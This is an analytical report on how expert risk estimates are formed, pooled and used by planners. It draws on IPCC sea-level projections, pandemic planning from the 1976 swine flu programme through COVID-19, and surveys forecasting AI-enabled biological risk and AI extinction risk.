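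The top of the IPCC's range fell from 0.88 metres in 2001 to 0.59 metres in 2007. *Evolution of 21st Century Sea-level Rise Projections* (Garner, Weiss and colleagues, 2018) attributes the drop mainly to the omission of Greenland's glaciers and West Antarctica's ice streams, but it also says that the 2001 report left out changes in West Antarctic ice flow. The IPCC explained that the 2001 range would have been similar to the 2007 range if both reports had treated uncertainty in the same way. The omission made the 2007 range incomplete, but it probably accounts for little of the drop.

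In 2013 the IPCC included faster ice flow, and its range for sea-level rise by 2100 under the highest emissions rose to 0.52–0.98 metres. The IPCC called this range "likely", meaning that it gave the range a probability of at least 66%. The range left out marine ice sheet instability, in which a glacier resting on a bed below sea level retreats faster and faster as the bed deepens inland. The IPCC thought this could add several tenths of a metre but could not estimate its likelihood precisely enough to include it. A planner who built to the top of the 2013 range accepted about a 17% chance of a higher sea, up from a nominal 5% with the 2007 range.

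In its 2021 report, the IPCC kept a likely range of 0.63 to 1.01 metres under very high emissions, but separately warned that it could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 and 5 metres by 2150. McInnes, Nicholls and colleagues (2024), in *Perspective on Regional Sea-level Change and Coastal Impacts*, explain that this higher projection came from expert elicitation and exploratory modelling, and that the IPCC had low confidence in it. The IPCC's 2021 *Summary for Policymakers* describes the evidence for such "low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes" in Antarctica as limited.

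| IPCC report | Range under the highest emissions | Probability attached to the range | Rapid ice loss beyond the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 0.26–0.59 m by the 2090s | 90%, if ice flow does not speed up | 0.1–0.2 m more in one example; larger values possible |
| 2013 | 0.52–0.98 m by 2100 | At least 66% | Several tenths of a metre more |
| 2021 | 0.63–1.01 m by 2100 | At least 66% | A total approaching 2 m |

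The format change in 2021 was meant to ensure that local guidance kept both the uncertainty that scientists could quantify and the uncertainty that they could not. *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users* reviews how local assessments had simplified earlier IPCC projections, and its findings influenced the new format. Planners can now see the high estimate, but they still have no probability of a 2-metre rise to weigh against the cost of preparing for it.

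### Do climate scientists err "on the side of least drama"?

Brysse and colleagues think the 2007 decision fits a wider pattern. Scientists value restraint and dispassion, so they demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one. Brysse and colleagues call this "erring on the side of least drama" and suggest that it may be stronger in groups that must reach a consensus than in individuals.

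Part of their evidence comes from interviews. Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole, told them that scientists' best guesses were often worse than the figures in the IPCC's reports. Neil Harris, who contributed to two of those reports, said both had underemphasised the more extreme possibilities. This is direct testimony that high estimates disappear during drafting, but it comes from two ozone scientists, and neither was speaking specifically about sea level.

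The interviews also suggest why scientists might fear overstating a risk more than understating it. In February 1992, NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, and no hole formed. Newspapers accused NASA of crying wolf, and a spokesman said that it would issue no more press releases "until we have a complete story to tell". Brysse and colleagues knew of no comparable case in which environmentalists had attacked scientists for not being dramatic enough.

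In 2001 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 mm a year on average, but from 1993 to 2006 it rose by 3.3 mm a year. One review put the rate at 3.4 mm a year over 15 years, about 80% above past IPCC projections. However, the sea rose more slowly than the median projection in the IPCC's first report, from 1990. Temperatures also rose more slowly than that report projected, but roughly in line with the three reports that followed.

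These comparisons moderately support the claim that the IPCC's central projections of sea level were too low, but they cover only about 15 years, and the reviews draw on much of the same data. They also provide little evidence about the upper tail, because a central projection can be too low while the upper limit is high enough, or the reverse.

Brysse and colleagues considered an alternative explanation, anchoring, after the economist Ross Garnaut suggested that scientists avoid straying far from the average view of their colleagues. They replied that this would produce errors in both directions, not consistent underestimates. But anchoring produces one-sided errors whenever the evidence keeps moving in one direction. If observations repeatedly show ice sheets losing mass faster than expected, scientists who adjust too little each time will underestimate the loss each time, whether or not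 they dislike drama.

The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2019), in *The best case for worst case scenarios*, rejects the thesis. He calls the examples "weak tea" and thinks they show a preference for quantitative over qualitative reasoning. He argues that plenty of scientists make dramatic predictions and that their colleagues object when the physics is poor. Schmidt and other critics attacked both predictions of the imminent loss of Arctic sea ice, made by extending a curve, and predictions of imminent global cooling. A scientist who signed himself Stefan replied below the essay that such predictions are exceptions. He thought that people who have always lived in a stable world find it hard to imagine a very different one, that colleagues ridicule scientists who make bold claims, and that consensus writing favours whatever most scientists can accept.

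Schmidt's explanation fits the 2007 decision at least as well as the "least drama" thesis does, since the writers left out what they could not calculate. Under either explanation, the omission mostly lowered the upper end of the range that planners received. It would be easier to tell the two explanations apart if scientists discovered a poorly understood process that slowed sea-level rise, because writers who prefer what they can calculate would leave it out, while writers who avoid drama would be quicker to include it.

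Garner and colleagues tested the thesis with a database of 74 studies published from 1983 to 2018. Most of the studies' upper estimates for high emissions were above the IPCC's. The researchers acknowledge that some of this gap comes from the choice of percentile. A normal curve with its 17th and 83rd percentiles at 0.52 and 0.98 metres, the IPCC's 2013 range, has its 95th percentile at about 1.15 metres. A study that fully agreed with the IPCC could therefore publish an upper estimate about 17 cm higher by reporting the 95th percentile.

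The rest of the gap is harder to dismiss. Upper projections published after the 2013 report reached 2.54 metres. Garner and colleagues also cite a survey in which most experts expected sea-level rise by 2100 to exceed the IPCC's likely range. They suggest that the IPCC relied on models that may respond too weakly to warming, that large author teams tend toward cautious conclusions, and that no coastal risk managers helped write the projections. They add that others tend to drop the IPCC's caveats when repeating its headline figures.

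The database also shows that individual scientists sometimes moved away from high estimates themselves, so the IPCC was not always suppressing estimates they still held. Upper projections fell from 1.3–1.8 metres in the 1980s to 0.6–0.9 metres by 2007. Much of the field had become more confident in a moderate rise shortly before changes in the ice sheets surprised researchers.

### What coastal planners use

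Hirschfeld, Behar and colleagues (2023) surveyed 253 coastal practitioners in 49 countries between November 2020 and August 2021 for *Global survey shows planners use widely varying sea-level rise projections*. Formal planning documents included sea-level projections in 72% of the practitioners' areas. The researchers could sort 143 of the answers into four standard formats.

| Format of the projection | Practitioners | Share | Median figures for 2100 |
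|---|---|---|---|
| One figure | 76 | 53% | 0.90 m |
| Low and high | 20 | 14% | 0.61 and 1.40 m |
| Low, intermediate and high | 28 | 20% | 0.42, 0.71 and 1.21 m |
| Low, intermediate, high and high-end | 19 | 13% | 0.53, 1.19, 1.91 and 3.05 m |

A single figure hides the upper tail, but it is not always low. The median single figure, 0.90 metres, is close to the top of the IPCC's 2013 range for its highest-emissions scenario. The figures ran from zero, in eight places, to 2.03 metres in Hayward, California. Hirschfeld and colleagues note that engineers eventually need one number to build to. They are concerned with whether planners considered a range before choosing that number, which the survey could not establish.

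The survey also cannot show how common each format is worldwide. The researchers found participants through personal contacts and referrals, and half worked in North America. Planners who ignore sea-level rise had little reason to answer. Some of the reported figures may include storm surges or sinking land, which would make them higher than a projection of the average sea level.

National and regional guidance seems to matter a lot. In Canada, 16 of the 19 practitioners with a standard format used a single figure. Most Canadian participants worked in British Columbia, where the guidance recommends considering a rise of 1 metre by 2100. In the United States, only 24% used a single figure, and 29% included a high-end scenario. Practitioners in both countries have access to the same research, so the science is unlikely to explain the difference.

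A second study, *Evaluating knowledge gaps in sea-level rise assessments from the United States* (Garner, Sosa and colleagues, 2023), compared local assessments with the regional projections in the IPCC's 2021 report. It found that at least 56% of the US communities examined understated the upper end of future sea-level rise. The underlying *Database of US Regional Sea-level Rise Assessment Reports (Current for 2021)* covers 54 locations, so 56% is about 30 of them.

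The figure is weaker evidence of misjudgement than it appears. The database contains the latest local report for each place up to the end of 2021, only months after the IPCC published its report, so few of the local writers could have used the benchmark. Many communities also had no upper estimate. In the South, 88% of projections for 2100 were single estimates, while 77% in the Northeast and 83% in the West included ranges. AGU's *Half of US coastal communities underestimate sea level risks* (2023) explains that many local policymakers, especially in the South, rely on one average figure. An average falls below the top of a range even when it is accurate.

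Such a community may still be badly prepared. Garner warns in the AGU's account that if the sea rises more than planned for, adapting infrastructure afterwards is very costly. The study found that many local documents omit the information needed to judge that risk, but it does not show that their writers believed the risk was small.

### The case against adopting extreme scenarios

Some governments quickly adopted high estimates. The ice-cliff model that projected 105 cm of sea-level rise from Antarctica appeared in 2016. *Evolving understanding of Antarctic ice-sheet physics and ambiguity in probabilistic sea-level projections* (2017) records that assessments for Boston and California soon used its results, and that a US federal task force considered how they might change the odds of different amounts of sea-level rise. California's 2018 guidance included an extreme scenario, H++, of about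 3 metres by 2100, which the state recommended for decisions with very little tolerance for risk.

The federal agencies later dropped their extreme scenario of 2.5 metres, in 2022. California dropped H++ in its 2024 guidance, and its highest scenario for 2100 is now about 2 metres. A city that had designed a project for 3 metres would have been planning for about 1 metre more than the state's new maximum.

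Research on ice cliffs had changed in the meantime, and the developers of the 2016 model had lowered their projection. Schmidt attributes the early revision of the ice-cliff claim to better statistics, not to a wish to make it less dramatic. McInnes and colleagues cite other models in which tall cliffs may collapse rapidly for only a short time. An analysis they favour puts high-end sea-level rise at 1.27 to 1.55 metres by 2100, well below the IPCC's 2 metres.

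McInnes and colleagues argue that swings in the high-end figures harmed planning. Over 11 years, the high-end figures in authoritative reports rose and fell by a metre or more, while the medians stayed roughly the same. A major construction project takes two or three decades to plan and build, so the high-end figure may change several times before the project is finished. By publishing more high-end figures, the IPCC drew attention to experimental results that other scientists had not yet replicated, and gave planners too little advice on how to use them. Hirschfeld and colleagues add that an extreme figure can lead the public to expect more expensive and disruptive measures than it needs.

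This is a strong argument against treating the newest extreme result as a building standard, but a weaker one for planning around the median, because even the lower high-end estimate is about 25% to 50% above the top of the IPCC's likely range for very high emissions. That estimate may also rise or fall again. McInnes and colleagues cite models in which seawater reaches beneath grounded ice and nearly doubles the projected rate of sea-level rise, and others in which the land rebounds as ice melts and slows the loss. One of their co-authors, Roderik van de Wal, led the analysis that produced the lower figure and took part in the 2015 reanalysis that cut an earlier expert panel's upper bound. His view deserves weight, but the two lower figures are not wholly independent.

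They favour spending money only on findings that several independent lines of good evidence support with medium or high confidence. Under this rule, California would probably not have adopted 3 metres. But a planner who followed it strictly would also set aside the IPCC's low-confidence warning of 2 metres, and in 2007 would probably have ignored accelerating ice loss, because published estimates of it were only just appearing. The rule protects planners from false alarms by making them wait for confirmation, which may come too late for a wall that takes 25 years to build.

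### Anchoring and other reasons for planning low

Some of the evidence is consistent with anchoring. McInnes and colleagues note that the IPCC's likely range stayed broadly similar in its 2013, 2019 and 2021 reports. The IPCC's writers may have started from the previous range and moved too little, or the evidence about likely outcomes may have changed little. Planners who take their figures from government guidance may never have formed their own estimate to adjust from.

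Planners can have several good reasons to prepare for a moderate rise without ruling out a large one, including a short project lifetime. In the studies that Garner, Weiss and colleagues compared, the 95th percentiles ranged from 0.21 to 0.48 metres for 2050 and from 0.53 to 2.43 metres for 2100. A planner who adds sand to a beach every few years can therefore largely ignore the dispute over Antarctica, but one choosing a site for a nuclear power station has to consider it.

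The choice of estimate also depends on how much harm a flood would do. The AGU's account contrasts a park, which can flood now and then without much damage, with a hospital, which should plan for the upper estimates. A city could sensibly plan for 0.5 metres at the park and 1.5 metres at the hospital while holding the same beliefs about sea-level rise. Money and staff also limit what planners do. Hirschfeld and colleagues suggest that some places lack the capacity for long-term planning, and that Japan's fear of tsunamis may have drawn attention away from a slower rise of 1 or 2 metres. Japan revised its national coastal policy in November 2020 to include sea-level rise.

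The best reason to start with a low wall is that officials can revise the plan later. Suppose a wall against a 1-metre rise costs 100 units and a wall against 2 metres costs 180. Stronger foundations that would let the town raise the lower wall later cost another 10, and raising it costs 90. If there is a 10% chance that the town will need the extra height, the flexible plan costs 110 + 0.1 × 90 = 119 units on average. It remains cheaper than the high wall unless that chance exceeds about 78%. An official who accepted the highest estimates might therefore still build the lower wall first.

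The calculation assumes that the town notices the danger in time. The research on near-term predictability suggested that Antarctica's contribution may be fairly predictable until about 2055 and much less so afterwards. If the ice sped up in 2060 and the town took 25 years to respond, the higher wall would not be ready until 2085. In the Tyndall Centre's *Global Study Finds Planners Using a Wide Variety of Sea-Level Rise Projections*, Hirschfeld recommends that plans specify in advance which changes in sea level will trigger further action. A low first stage needs such triggers and room to expand, because without them the town is exposed if the high estimates are right.

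The surveys cannot separate these reasons from anchoring. Hirschfeld and colleagues could not match planners' figures to particular projects, and neither survey included a question about what figure a planner had used before. A better test would give planners the same project and the same new projections, but vary the figure in their existing plan. If those who started at 0.5 metres chose lower walls than those who started at 1.5 metres, anchoring would be the likely cause. The COP21 experiment, in which officials stayed close to their earlier beliefs about warming, makes such a result plausible. Anchoring would apply in both directions, so planners who had worked for years with California's 3 metre figure might now be slow to adopt a lower one.

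## Pandemics: expert warnings, planning scenarios and what followed

An expert's warning of a pandemic next winter can be checked much sooner than an estimate of the sea level in 2100. Governments have also acted on such warnings within weeks, and investigators later interviewed the officials and experts involved. Some risk estimates can therefore be traced from the experts to the decision-makers.

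### The swine flu programme of 1976

In early 1976, a recruit died during an influenza outbreak at Fort Dix, an army training centre in New Jersey. Tests linked his case and some others to a swine flu virus related to the one that scientists blamed for the 1918 pandemic, which killed about half a million Americans. Investigators confirmed 13 cases and estimated that up to 500 recruits had caught the virus, but they found no human outbreak elsewhere.

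*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) uses files and interviews to reconstruct how this outbreak led to a plan to vaccinate the entire US population. The government's vaccine advisers met on 10 March. Most of those present privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%. Edwin Kilbourne, one of the country's most respected influenza specialists, thought a pandemic very likely, though he expected a fairly mild one. Nobody stated a number, because the figures were personal judgements and not scientific facts.

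Officials then described the risk in stronger terms at each step up the government. Within three days David Sencer, the director of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), wrote a memo describing a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu and mentioning the link to 1918. He asked for $134 million to vaccinate everyone. On 15 March, after meeting Sencer, the health secretary, David Mathews, wrote to the budget director that according to projections the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976". This was twice the 1918 toll, in a population that had since doubled.

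None of the advisers had predicted anything like this. Neustadt and Fineberg point out that some of them may have had one probability in mind for a pandemic and another for its being as severe as that of 1918. If both were 2%, the chance of a repeat of 1918 was 0.04%, or one in 2,500. If both were 20%, it was 4%. If a repeat would have killed a million people, the expected toll was between 400 and 40,000. The programme would have cost between about $3,350 and $335,000 per expected death, before counting any harm from the vaccine. At the higher probabilities, an official could have defended the programme without exaggerating the danger.

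Mathews asked for the probability, and an aide told him it was unknown. He took this to mean it was above zero, which he considered enough. He thought no politician could tell voters after a pandemic that a 2% or 5% chance had seemed too low to spend money on. President Gerald Ford also heard that the probability was unknown. Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, refused to give him a number, except for once offering "one to 99", which could mean a 1% chance or anything from 1% to 99%.

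On 24 March Ford met a group of scientists at the White House and asked for a show of hands on whether to proceed, and every hand went up. When he asked for objections, nobody spoke, and he announced the vaccination programme that afternoon. One of the experts later regretted not telling him that vaccination should wait until the threat was clearly real.

These events count against the idea that decision-makers generally settle on figures that are too low. Officials committed to an unprecedented programme without agreeing on a probability, and the views that did not reach the president were the cautious ones. Russell Alexander, one of the advisers, had asked when the government should stockpile the vaccine instead of using it. Sencer, who chaired the meeting, did not pursue the question, and Alexander was not among the scientists at the White House. Some CDC staff told CBS News privately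 that the evidence did not justify mass vaccination.

Sencer's staff rejected a stockpile because vaccination takes two weeks to produce immunity, and they feared that air travel would spread the virus faster than clinics could respond. Waiting to vaccinate would also have saved little money, since the vaccine itself accounted for $100 million of the $134 million, so the main benefit would have been medical. The pandemic never came, but clinics began vaccinating in October and had reached more than 40 million people by December, when the government suspended the programme because of cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a side effect that often causes paralysis and is sometimes fatal.

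This was the most likely outcome by the experts' own private estimates, so it does not prove that ordering the vaccine was a mistake. An equally improbable disaster might have seemed much less urgent to officials if nobody remembered one like it and no profession was eager to fight it. Cooper's father, a physician, had told him terrible stories about the 1918 pandemic, and Mathews gave Ford a new book about it. Several of the advisers also saw a chance to demonstrate the value of preventive medicine.

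### Bird flu and the pandemic of 2009

By late 2004, many experts feared that the bird flu virus H5N1 might soon cause a catastrophic pandemic, according to the *Pandemic Flu and Other Infectious Diseases Index*, a guide to writings on risk communication. Bruine de Bruin, Fischhoff and colleagues (2006) surveyed 19 medical experts and 17 experts from related fields at a meeting on pandemic influenza. The medical experts' median estimate was a 15% chance that the virus would begin to spread efficiently between people within three years. If it did, they saw almost no chance of adequate vaccines or antiviral drugs.

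In announcing the results, Carnegie Mellon University reported that both groups put most hope in better global surveillance and, once a pandemic had begun, in hand washing, masks and social distancing. Researchers had not yet extensively studied how well such measures worked.

In November 2005, the year before the survey was published, US President George W. Bush announced a strategy that required $7.1 billion in emergency funds. *Avian Influenza Facts and Fiction (2005)* lists $5 billion for vaccine production, vaccines and treatments as the largest item. The request was more than 50 times the budget of the 1976 programme, without adjusting for inflation, and most of it addressed the shortage that the medical experts expected.

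H5N1 had not caused a pandemic by October 2014. This is weak evidence against an estimate of 15% over three years. If the virus did not begin to spread efficiently in those three years, the result favours an estimate of 1% over one of 15% by only 1.16 to 1. A different virus, H1N1, caused a pandemic in 2009, but it was much milder than the one experts had feared.

Oliver, of the London School of Economics, relates the British government's response in 2009 to ambiguity aversion, a dislike of risks whose probability is unknown. He connects it to the appeal of the precautionary principle when the worst outcome would be catastrophic. Mathews reacted similarly to the word "unknown" in 1976. Some officials may therefore find an unknown probability more alarming than a low one.

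### Britain's plan for one kind of pandemic

Britain took influenza seriously but prepared poorly for other diseases. *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024) presents the first findings of the UK's public inquiry into COVID-19. The government had only one pandemic strategy, written for influenza in 2011, and virtually abandoned it when COVID-19 arrived. Hallett, who chairs the inquiry, concludes that the UK "prepared for the wrong pandemic", and that even its influenza preparations were inadequate for a global pandemic of this kind.

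Officials had not considered that a new infectious disease might become a pandemic and require contact tracing as a first step, according to *Covid-19 Inquiry*, City AM's news report on the inquiry's findings. They had also held no exercises for mass testing, mass contact tracing, compulsory social distancing or lockdowns. Hallett thought they could and should have assessed the risk of a new pathogen causing a pandemic.

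Leaving a scenario out of an assessment is a different error from choosing the median over the mean, because no expert is asked to estimate the missing risk. Suppose the annual chance of a severe pandemic was 2% from influenza and 1% from another virus. An assessment that covered only influenza would miss a third of the risk, even if every expert judged influenza perfectly and the government planned for the 95th percentile of influenza deaths.

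Hallett also found that ministers heard too narrow a range of scientific opinion and did not sufficiently challenge the advice they received. Advisers lacked the freedom to express dissenting views, and "groupthink" often undermined their advice. Under such conditions, a minority who thought the risk was high could easily go unheard, much as people in advice experiments discounted opinions far from the rest. The same could happen to a minority who thought the risk was low. At the White House in 1976, the same reluctance to dissent had helped an alarming view to prevail. When advice is not challenged enough, the majority view is therefore more likely to prevail, whether it overestimates or underestimates the risk.

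Beliefs about the risk were only one constraint on British planning. Hallett acknowledges that politicians have limited money and may put immediate problems ahead of an event that may never happen. A minister could have accepted a high estimate of the risk and still spent the money on hospitals.

Nen.press' *COVID verdict* describes the inquiry's second report, which found that the four UK governments had often done "too little, too late", even after the disease arrived. This supports the worry about weak responses to high risks, though by then officials were dealing with an actual outbreak.

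### Early forecasts of COVID-19

In *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021) scored forecasts that 140 UK experts had made in spring 2020, nearly all between 7 and 16 April. The experts included epidemiologists, statisticians, mathematical modellers and clinicians. For each of four quantities, they gave a best guess and a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true value.

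| Quantity at the end of 2020 | Experts' median | Outcome | Share of experts' ranges that contained it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 30,000 | 75,346 | 36% |
| UK infections | 4 million | 6.4 million | 40% |
| UK deaths per 1,000 infections | 9.5 | 11.8 | 57% |
| Worldwide deaths per 1,000 infections | 10 | 4.55 | 42% |

All the outcomes except UK deaths are estimates. The experts' medians were too low for three of the quantities and more than double the outcome for the fourth. Their most consistent fault was overconfidence, since their ranges contained the outcome less often than the roughly 75% expected of well-calibrated ranges. Asking for a best guess first may have made this worse, because the experts may have anchored their ranges on it.

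Experts who predicted more UK deaths than their colleagues were mostly closer to the actual number. The median forecast was 30,000, and about half the experts gave a figure between 15,000 and 45,000. Any forecast between 30,000 and about 120,000 was closer to the outcome than the median, but a forecast of 200,000 was further away, whether measured by difference or by ratio. A planner would have done better to move towards the high estimates than to adopt the highest one.

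The experts' estimates were also closer to the outcome than the public's. The median estimate among 2,086 laypeople was 20,000 deaths, and only 10% of their ranges contained the actual number. *Predicting the COVID-19 Pandemic*, based on a UK survey from March 2020, similarly found that health workers and other members of the public underestimated the pandemic's size and duration, though health workers did better.

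Anchoring could have added to the experts' error. In the pooled advice experiments, people moved an average of 37% of the way towards the advice they received. A reader who began at 20,000 deaths and moved that far towards the experts' median of 30,000 would have reached an estimate of 23,700, less than a third of the actual toll. Most of that shortfall would come from the experts' median being too low rather than from the reader's reluctance to accept it.

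Recchia and colleagues recruited their experts through social media, and few of them may have advised the government. *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (McAndrew and Reich, 2022) reports surveys of a more specialised group. From February to May 2020, 41 modellers of infectious disease took part in at least one of 13 weekly surveys about the United States. The researchers combined the experts' whole probability distributions with equal weights, and sent the survey results directly to state and federal health agencies.

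Five of the surveys included a question about US deaths by the end of 2020. The pooled central estimates ran from 150,000 to just over 250,000, below the reported toll of 336,802, but every pooled range included that toll. In mid-March, when fewer than 100 Americans had died, the pooled forecast put the chance of more than 100,000 deaths at 66% and of more than 250,000 at about 45%. An official who looked only at the central estimate would have expected too few deaths, even though the whole distribution gave good reason to prepare for a worse outcome.

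Officials also had lower figures available. A model that the federal government used in late March predicted 81,000 deaths and an end to the outbreak by early August. On 31 March, government scientists announced an upper estimate of 240,000 deaths. In a survey that McAndrew and Reich had begun the day before, the experts' pooled forecast gave a 46% chance of more than 250,000 deaths. The government's upper estimate was therefore close to the middle of the experts' distribution. The two may have relied on different assumptions about restrictions, but this is the clearest sign among the pandemic cases that a published figure understated the upper tail of expert opinion.

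In the UK and the US, the high estimates of deaths were generally nearer the truth, but the most extreme ones were not. The upper ends of the American ranges fell between 517,000 and 1.7 million. Pooled estimates also sometimes gave too little weight to high outcomes. Recchia and colleagues cite a mid-March survey in which 18 of the American modellers estimated how many cases the country would have reported by 29 March. The actual count was 139,061, which was above the highest figure that 15 of them had considered possible and above the pooled 80% range, which ended at 81,500.

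The American experts improved with practice. In the first four surveys, their central forecast of the coming week's cases was on average 51% too low. In the other nine, it was off by an average of 2.5%. McAndrew and Reich had started giving them feedback on earlier forecasts in March, although the experts also had better data by then. Weighting experts by their past accuracy did not clearly outperform weighting them equally, because the same people were not consistently the most accurate.

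Forecasts made during the 2014 Ebola outbreak had erred in the opposite direction. Recchia and colleagues cite an analysis in which only 37% of predictions came within 50% of the actual number of deaths. Even among seven forecasts meant as best cases, four were too high. Always favouring the higher estimate would have helped in 2020 but made the Ebola forecasts worse.

### Forecasts of epidemics that AI helps to cause

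Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey about a kind of epidemic that has not yet happened. In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) estimated the chance that people would accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. They then gave new estimates under different assumptions about large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots.

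| Assumption | Experts' median risk for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| AI enables this, but safeguards are in place | 0.4% |

The safeguards were measures by AI companies to stop users from bypassing a model's restrictions, and a law requiring sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. The superforecasters' answers were similar to the experts', whereas in the 2022 existential risk tournament covered by *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, superforecasters mostly gave lower estimates of biological risk than experts did.

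Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. An official who had read only the headline figure of 0.3% would have been relying on an estimate from people most of whom thought this capability was years away. According to the experts' own conditional answers, AI reaching this level should have raised the figure about fivefold.

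An increase in annual probability from 0.3% to 1.5% adds at least 1,200 expected deaths a year, and possibly many more, because every epidemic covered by the question kills more than 100,000 people. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a separate analysis, estimates 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed that analysis and gave similar median estimates, but with great uncertainty.

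*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a later survey of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, which gives a better idea of how much forecasters disagree. The question was slightly broader because it also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The median was again 0.3%, but a quarter of the forecasters gave 0.005% or less and a quarter gave 1% or more, a 200-fold gap between the quartiles.

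The direction of the skew in these answers depends on the scale. In percentage points, the upper limit is further from the median than the lower limit is. In ratios, the lower limit is further away, because the median is 60 times the lower limit while the upper limit is only about 3 times the median. The midpoint between the two limits is about 0.5% on an ordinary scale but 0.07% on a logarithmic one, so the choice between the mean and the geometric mean of odds would matter a great deal.

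This survey took place after the discovery about o3, but its median was still below 1.5%. The participants and the question differed, which may explain part of the gap. Forecasters may also have doubted that good answers on a virology test would help an amateur in a laboratory. A randomised trial by Active Site, a non-profit organisation, soon provided some support for that doubt. In the trial, 153 novices had eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks similar to those needed to reconstruct a virus. Of those with both AI models and the internet, 5.2% completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet.

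The median forecaster had expected 27% and 12%. Higher estimates were less accurate here. Virologists were furthest off, with medians of 40% and 30%, and superforecasters were closest, with 16% and 8%. But forecasters' accuracy on the trial was a weak predictor of their views on epidemics. The 15 most accurate forecasters put the risk for 2028 at 0.18%, not far below the median for the whole group.

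Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, having seen the trial's results and one another's forecasts. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the answers moved closer together. The forecasters may have converged partly because of the new evidence and partly because they did not want to stand out, but the survey cannot separate the two effects.

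The trial was not strong evidence that AI gives no help, because only about four people succeeded in one group and five in the other, too few to detect a moderate effect. The trial also tested models from the summer of 2025. Forecasters expected to raise their risk estimates if a repeat with newer models had a different result. Their median estimate for 2028 would be 0.7% if 25% of novices with AI succeeded and 5% of those without it did. It would be 1.3% if half of the novices with AI succeeded.

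### What hindsight can show

People remember the 1976 vaccination programme because no pandemic followed, and Britain's influenza plan because one did. Suppose officials know that each of 20 outbreaks has a 10% chance of becoming a pandemic. On average, two will. If officials launch a vaccination programme every time, the public will remember up to 18 expensive false alarms. If they never launch one, the public will remember two disasters and forget the 18 outbreaks that died out. Officials will look alarmist in the first case and complacent in the second, even though their estimate was correct in both.

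Hindsight may also have lowered the estimates. Neustadt and Fineberg collected the range of 2% to 20% more than a year after the advisers had met, when everyone knew there had been no pandemic. People often overestimate how strongly they had expected what later happened, so the advisers may have been more worried in March 1976 than they recalled. Mathews believed that some of the scientists "waffled later". If he was right, Sencer's phrase "strong possibility" was closer to their views at the time than it now appears.

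Hallett argues that the enormous cost of COVID-19 proves the value of spending on preparedness, but that value also depends on the probability of a pandemic. A testing system that cost £1 billion a year and would save £150 billion in a pandemic would be worth the money only if the annual chance of a pandemic were above about 0.7%. COVID-19 provided much more information about the possible size of such a loss than about how often one will occur.

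Forecasts recorded in advance don't rely on memory, but researchers can still choose which forecasts to study. COVID-19 attracted unusual attention because it became so large. Judging forecasters only on the largest outbreaks favours alarmists, as in the simulation by Lerch and colleagues. A fairer test would include experts' forecasts for every outbreak that caused concern, including those that soon ended.

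The surveys about AI named 2028 in advance, so nobody can select that year afterwards because of what happened in it. But a single year provides almost no information about such small probabilities. If 2028 passes without an epidemic of the kind described, that will favour an estimate of 0.3% over one of 1.5% by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.01 to 1.

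## What surveys of AI extinction risk have found

Superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave a median of 0.38% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. People at a public event on AI risk in 2026 gave a median of about 50% for extinction or severe disempowerment. The organisers asked different groups about different outcomes, using different wording. Individual answers vary even more than the medians. In one tournament, the highest estimate was billions of times the lowest nonzero estimate.

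### The AI Impacts survey of 2023

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the 2023 results. For that survey, AI Impacts tried to contact everyone who had published in 2022 at six leading AI conferences and journals. It found about 18,500 working email addresses, and 2,778 people (15%) responded. It offered each participant $50 and described the topic in the invitation only as the future of AI progress.

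Both 16.2% and 14.4% are cited as the survey's mean because they come from different questions. Each researcher received one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The first had no time limit, the second covered the next 100 years, and the third covered only cases in which humans fail to control advanced AI. Nearly all the researchers also answered a question about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They divided 100% probability among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of an extremely bad one.

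| Outcome in the question | Researchers | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI, no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| The same, from human inability to control AI, no time limit | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

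The median answer to the question without a time limit was 5%, but the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points, so at least a quarter of the researchers answered 19% or more. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, used the same 1,321 answers and found that the middle 90% ran from 0% to 70%. The minority who gave high answers is therefore about as large a share as the two experts in the panel of ten, but its members disagree widely with one another.

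An analyst who uses the geometric mean of odds has to drop any answers of zero or replace them with a small number. If exactly 5% of the researchers answered zero, replacing each zero with one in a billion instead of one in a thousand would halve the pooled odds. The median would stay at 5%, and the mean would hardly change.

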